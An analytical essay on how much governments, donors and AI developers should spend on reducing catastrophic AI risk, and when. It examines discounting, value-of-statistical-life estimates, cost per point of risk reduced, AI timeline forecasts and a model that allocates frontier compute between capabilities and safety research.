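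These doubts are reasonable, but they don't justify treating a constant 20% risk per century as certain. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is less than one in 10^900, and nobody can be that sure of extinction. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a constant risk and only a 10% chance to the most hopeful case in the table, in which the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16v on average. Most of that value comes from the hopeful case because it discounts the future least, as also happens when interest rates are uncertain. But a 10% chance is far more likely than the one-in-a-trillion gamble.

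### What a zero rate means for a firm

For most harm that firms cause, the dispute about δ makes little difference. Even at Nordhaus's 1.5%, a death 30 years from now has 64% of the weight of a death today. In 1984, DuPont's neighbours had a strong moral claim against the company that didn't depend on strong longtermism or even on a δ of zero. The choice of δ is decisive only when the harm is a century or more away or would end human history.

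A manager's ethical view that δ should be zero also wouldn't change the firm's financial calculation. Investors who require a 7% return would still value the $10 million safety project at $3.4 million if it saved the firm an expected $100 million in 50 years, and at nothing if all the benefit went to outsiders.

A manager with moral reasons to fund the project would therefore be asking shareholders to give up $6.6 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. Some shareholders might agree, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh such reasons against profit. Most firms would need a financial incentive from outside. A government or donor who accepts the moral case could pay the firm the missing $6.6 million, or the government could charge it at least that much each time it refuses the work.

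## How much to spend on safety, and when

A government that pays firms for safety work, or charges them for refusing it, has to decide how much the work is worth. Economists get high figures for the largest dangers even when they give future generations no weight, because people alive today will pay a lot to reduce their own risk of dying.

### What people would pay to avoid a 1% risk

US agencies put a price on safety by studying how much people pay to reduce small risks, or how much extra they demand in wages to accept them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

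*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the yearly US output of about $85,000 per person. The sum is so large because it reflects the value of all of a person's remaining years. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. One weakness is that the $10 million figure comes from studies of much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and people may not pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large.

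Jones supports the figure with a comparison to Covid-19. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and Americans cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The pandemic shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger the size of Covid. As Jones acknowledges, it doesn't show that the losses were worth accepting. People facing Covid could also already see others dying, unlike those weighing the risk from AI.

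### From willingness to pay to a budget

What people would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on a sensible budget, because spending may not remove it. Jones's model therefore needs an assumption about effectiveness:

risk left = R × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − k)^Y]

R is the risk with no spending, m is the share of R that spending could ever remove, and k is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, R is 1%, m and k are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. The model's best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years (Y = 1.58), which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

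| Change to the baseline | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

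Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These budgets look too high by Jones's own measure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the March 2025 version of the paper measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. The model therefore counts ten years of spending as if it were one.

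With consistent units, the first dollar is worth spending only if −ln(1 − k) × W is greater than 1, where k measures how effective spending is and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, −ln(1 − k) is 0.69 and W is 0.6, so the product is 0.42 and the best budget is zero. This is a poor argument for spending nothing, because Jones chose k to illustrate the model and didn't base it on a measurement. If spending is much more effective than the baseline assumes, a large budget is easily justified.

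### A programme with a price

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of things a government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, a typical American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

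The programme includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network that monitors waste water for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, a total rounded up to $400 billion. The AI research accounts for at most $10 billion.

They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each. Even if the government paid the whole cost at the start and the benefit came only after ten years, the benefit would still be worth $646 billion when discounted at 7%. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test that counted only them.

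If the same $1.27 trillion benefit came after 50 years, it would be worth only $43 billion today at a 7% discount rate, and the programme would fail a cost-benefit test. At 2%, the benefit would be worth about $470 billion and the programme would still pass.

The support for the 0.1-point estimate is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but give no measurements for either figure. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, or 1 world in 1,600, so the more cautious 0.1-point estimate leaves little room for error. With 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

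The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it can be based on how often they have happened. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If spending reduced the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8%, it would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the programme costs. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of that kind.

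### How much risk a dollar removes

The estimates of effectiveness differ far more than the discount rates do. The table compares the cost of removing one percentage point of catastrophic risk. The figure from Jones's baseline applies to the first dollars spent, while the other two are averages that their sources assume. Greaves and MacAskill's figure comes from their case for strong longtermism.

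| Source | Cost of removing one percentage point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | about $81 trillion | A year of US GDP removes half of the removable risk |
| Shulman and Thornley | $4 trillion | The programme prevents a catastrophe in 1 world in 1,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 trillion | $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes |

The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest. By comparison, discounting at 3% instead of 7% raises the value of a benefit ten years away by less than 50%. Using Jones's values, a percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to Americans, which easily justifies paying $4 trillion but not $81 trillion. With Shulman and Thornley's cost and consistent units, Jones's model gives a best budget of roughly 1.4% of GDP a year. This is close to the 1% that Jones's paper defends, but it depends entirely on Shulman and Thornley's cost, which is a guess.

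The case for a modest initial budget is stronger than the case for a very large one. If cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI would pay for itself with a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing one. It is hard to be confident that well-chosen research has a smaller chance than that. Spending several percent of GDP would be justified only if the research stayed productive long after the best projects were funded.

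### What longtermism adds

Longtermism changes the amount worth spending on safety less than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund most of the measures longtermists want, because a measure that prevents extinction also saves people alive now. Longtermists would also fund measures whose benefits to present people don't cover their cost, but each extra measure would achieve less.

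In one example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but if both are adopted, the second removes only 0.25 because the first has already halved the risk.

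Shulman and Thornley make an exception for goods that do little for the present generation, such as refuges where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. A refuge would save too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges without going against their wishes. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more.

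The conclusion that ordinary analysis justifies "almost as much" safety as longtermism is less secure than the rest. It assumes that returns on safety spending fall steeply, which Shulman and Thornley illustrate but do not measure. If only expensive measures worked, such as long delays to new technology, the two approaches would lead to very different policies.

### If the danger is close

Much AI safety research pays off late only if the systems it is meant to control are decades away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects them much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

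Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Other observers expect a longer wait. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, posted before the update, gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, which doesn't contradict a forecast for later that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the group's earlier scenario. At that pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

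In an older survey, from 2022, machine learning researchers gave even odds that AI would beat human workers at every task by 2059. Shulman and Thornley caution that small changes in wording had moved the answers to a previous survey implausibly far. Even so, expecting a delay that long changes the calculation a lot. The table applies three forecasts to the $10 million project with an expected saving of $100 million, counting from the end of 2026.

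| When the saving arrives | Value today at 2% | At 7% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $98 million | $93 million | $87 million |
| Mid-2029 | $95 million | $84 million | $71 million |
| End of 2059 | $52 million | $11 million | $1 million |

At a 15% hurdle rate, the project at least breaks even if its payoff arrives within about 16.5 years, by mid-2043. A developer that expects dangerous systems within three years therefore can't cite discounting as a reason to refuse it.

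The externality is a far better explanation than discounting. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees and is worth $1 trillion. Removing a 1% risk of a disaster that would kill everyone is worth $500 million to the employees, at $100,000 each, and $10 billion to the shareholders, at 1% of the company's value. At the same rate per person as for employees, it is worth $33 trillion to Americans as a whole. Discounting at 15% a year removes 13% of the value of a benefit that arrives a year later, while counting only employees and shareholders removes more than 99.9% of the value here. Jones also points to "huge externalities" in AI development and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

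Forecasts that the danger will arrive soon don't favour all safety work, however. A research programme that needs ten years is of little use if the danger arrives in two, so even a patient funder might reasonably drop it. A developer that expects an enormous prize in 2027 also loses more by pausing, as in the racing models.

A funder should prepare for several possible dates for fully automated coding, because forecasts of it are unstable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts then barely changed until August. They shortened sharply in November because of an acceleration that had a probability of less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

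### Reasons to wait

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Toby Ord described a trade-off between knowledge and influence. People who work on a problem early don't yet know which technology will cause the danger or what will help, so later work is better aimed. But early work can set the direction of a field before its habits and institutions become hard to change, and it can train people who go on to train others. For example, a researcher in 2014 could help create a field whose members would later test today's language models, even though those models didn't exist yet.

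Ord's argument suggests that building a field should come early, while detailed work on particular systems should wait until those systems exist or are close. If dangerous AI is a year or two away, recruiting students who will graduate in 2031 would do little about that danger, though it could still help with later ones.

Donors can also invest their money now and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors may do more good this way, because impatient donors will fund today's opportunities anyway and leave too little for later. At a 5% return after inflation, $10 million becomes $43 million in 30 years. Waiting works only if the money stays safe, later trustees share the donor's aims, and good opportunities remain.

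A simple calculation shows how much the last condition affects the answer. Suppose that each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of extra good. The best share of the fund to spend each year is then the donor's discount rate plus the yearly chance that the opportunity disappears, whatever return the fund earns. A donor with a discount rate of zero and a 1% yearly chance of losing the opportunity should spend 1% of the fund a year. A donor with the same discount rate but an even chance of losing the opportunity within two years should spend about 35% a year.

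In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model for funders of AI safety. In it, money buys research and influence, which build up but also go out of date, and success depends on how much of each exists when advanced AI arrives. They concluded that funders should probably be spending faster than they were.

Suppose research loses 20% of its value each year and invested money grows by 5%. If AI will certainly arrive in five years, a dollar held until then buys almost four times as much useful research as a dollar spent now. If AI arrives after one year, a dollar still being held has bought no research. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to spend some money early. Diminishing returns are another, because a field can't use a whole fund well in the last month before AI arrives.

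### Early safety research in Gan's model

Once AI systems are themselves dangerous, early safety research has another advantage, because it protects people during everything that follows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control.

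Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard rate by e^(−S). Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the danger from then on. If H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose the hazard adds 0.2 to H in each of three periods, for a total of 0.6 and a 45% chance of catastrophe. A discovery that halves the hazard before the first period lowers H to 0.3 and the chance to 26%. If the same discovery comes before the third period, H falls only to 0.5 and the chance to 39%.

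At full speed, the developer in the scenario gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator then makes it do more safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. If safety's share is constant, it gets 14.8% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead starts by giving safety more than a third and cuts that to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint, the probability falls to 51%. Most of the improvement comes from giving safety more computing power, and about 7 points come from providing it sooner.

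Spending computing power on safety early also takes less service away from customers in this scenario. The developer's computing power doubles every six months and its models improve, so a given share of its chips provides much less service at the start than at the end. A developer that put off most of its safety work, as OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge seemed to allow, would leave the early dangers unaddressed and take computing power from customers when they valued it most.

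### The assumptions behind 75% and 51%

The 75% is a judgment from an AI Futures Project example, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates. If the starting probability is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the plan removes about half of H.

The productivity of safety research is also an assumption. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be for the pause to produce that reduction. The table shows how the early-spending plan's result changes with some of the assumptions.

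| Assumption | Catastrophe at full speed | With early safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 51% |
| Lower starting danger | 25% | 14% |
| The pause would leave a 30% risk | 75% | 43% |
| The pause would leave a 50% risk | 75% | 58% |
| The period lasts 36 months | 75% | 25% |
| Half of the danger comes in the second half of development, instead of three quarters | 75% | 51% |

The length of the period and the productivity of research clearly matter, while the exact pattern of danger matters little. Doubling the period helps because the same share of computing power can then produce knowledge for twice as many months.

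Another important assumption is that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because a safe system then helps to control its successors. If the danger instead continued at its final level and fell only as knowledge grew, a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower the probability of catastrophe from 99.98% to 99.25%. If research were a quarter as productive as in the baseline, with the underlying danger unchanged, the same share would lower the probability from 98% to 97%.

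Gan (2026) notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. Safety research may also become more productive as AI improves, which would be a reason to wait. In the baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the period but don't make safety research any more productive. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive for later spending to be the better choice at any point. If AI helped safety researchers as much as it helps capability researchers, that condition would hold, and some delay might be better, though it would mean less protection in the meantime.

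The companion paper also considers doing the safety research before any further development. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety research. In the scenario, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The plan works only if research is at least about 70% as productive as Gan assumes and rivals can't overtake the developer within a year.

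Uncertainty about productivity matters less for dividing a fixed budget than for setting its size. Gan tested constant safety shares under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety research did not also make models more capable, a share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best share tested. In the other three, where it did, the gap was as large as 6 to 8 points.

Gan also asks who should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers means worse service for them now. Taking it from capability research gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, it should come from customers if they can use the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. The answer also changes if more than about 64% of computing power goes to research at the start.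 According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although this share includes free users and internal use as well as research. On those figures, slowing capability research would be the better choice.

The developer in Gan's model has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's plan. A real company would lose revenue from the first month if it took computing power from customers, and might lose its lead if it took that power from capability research instead.
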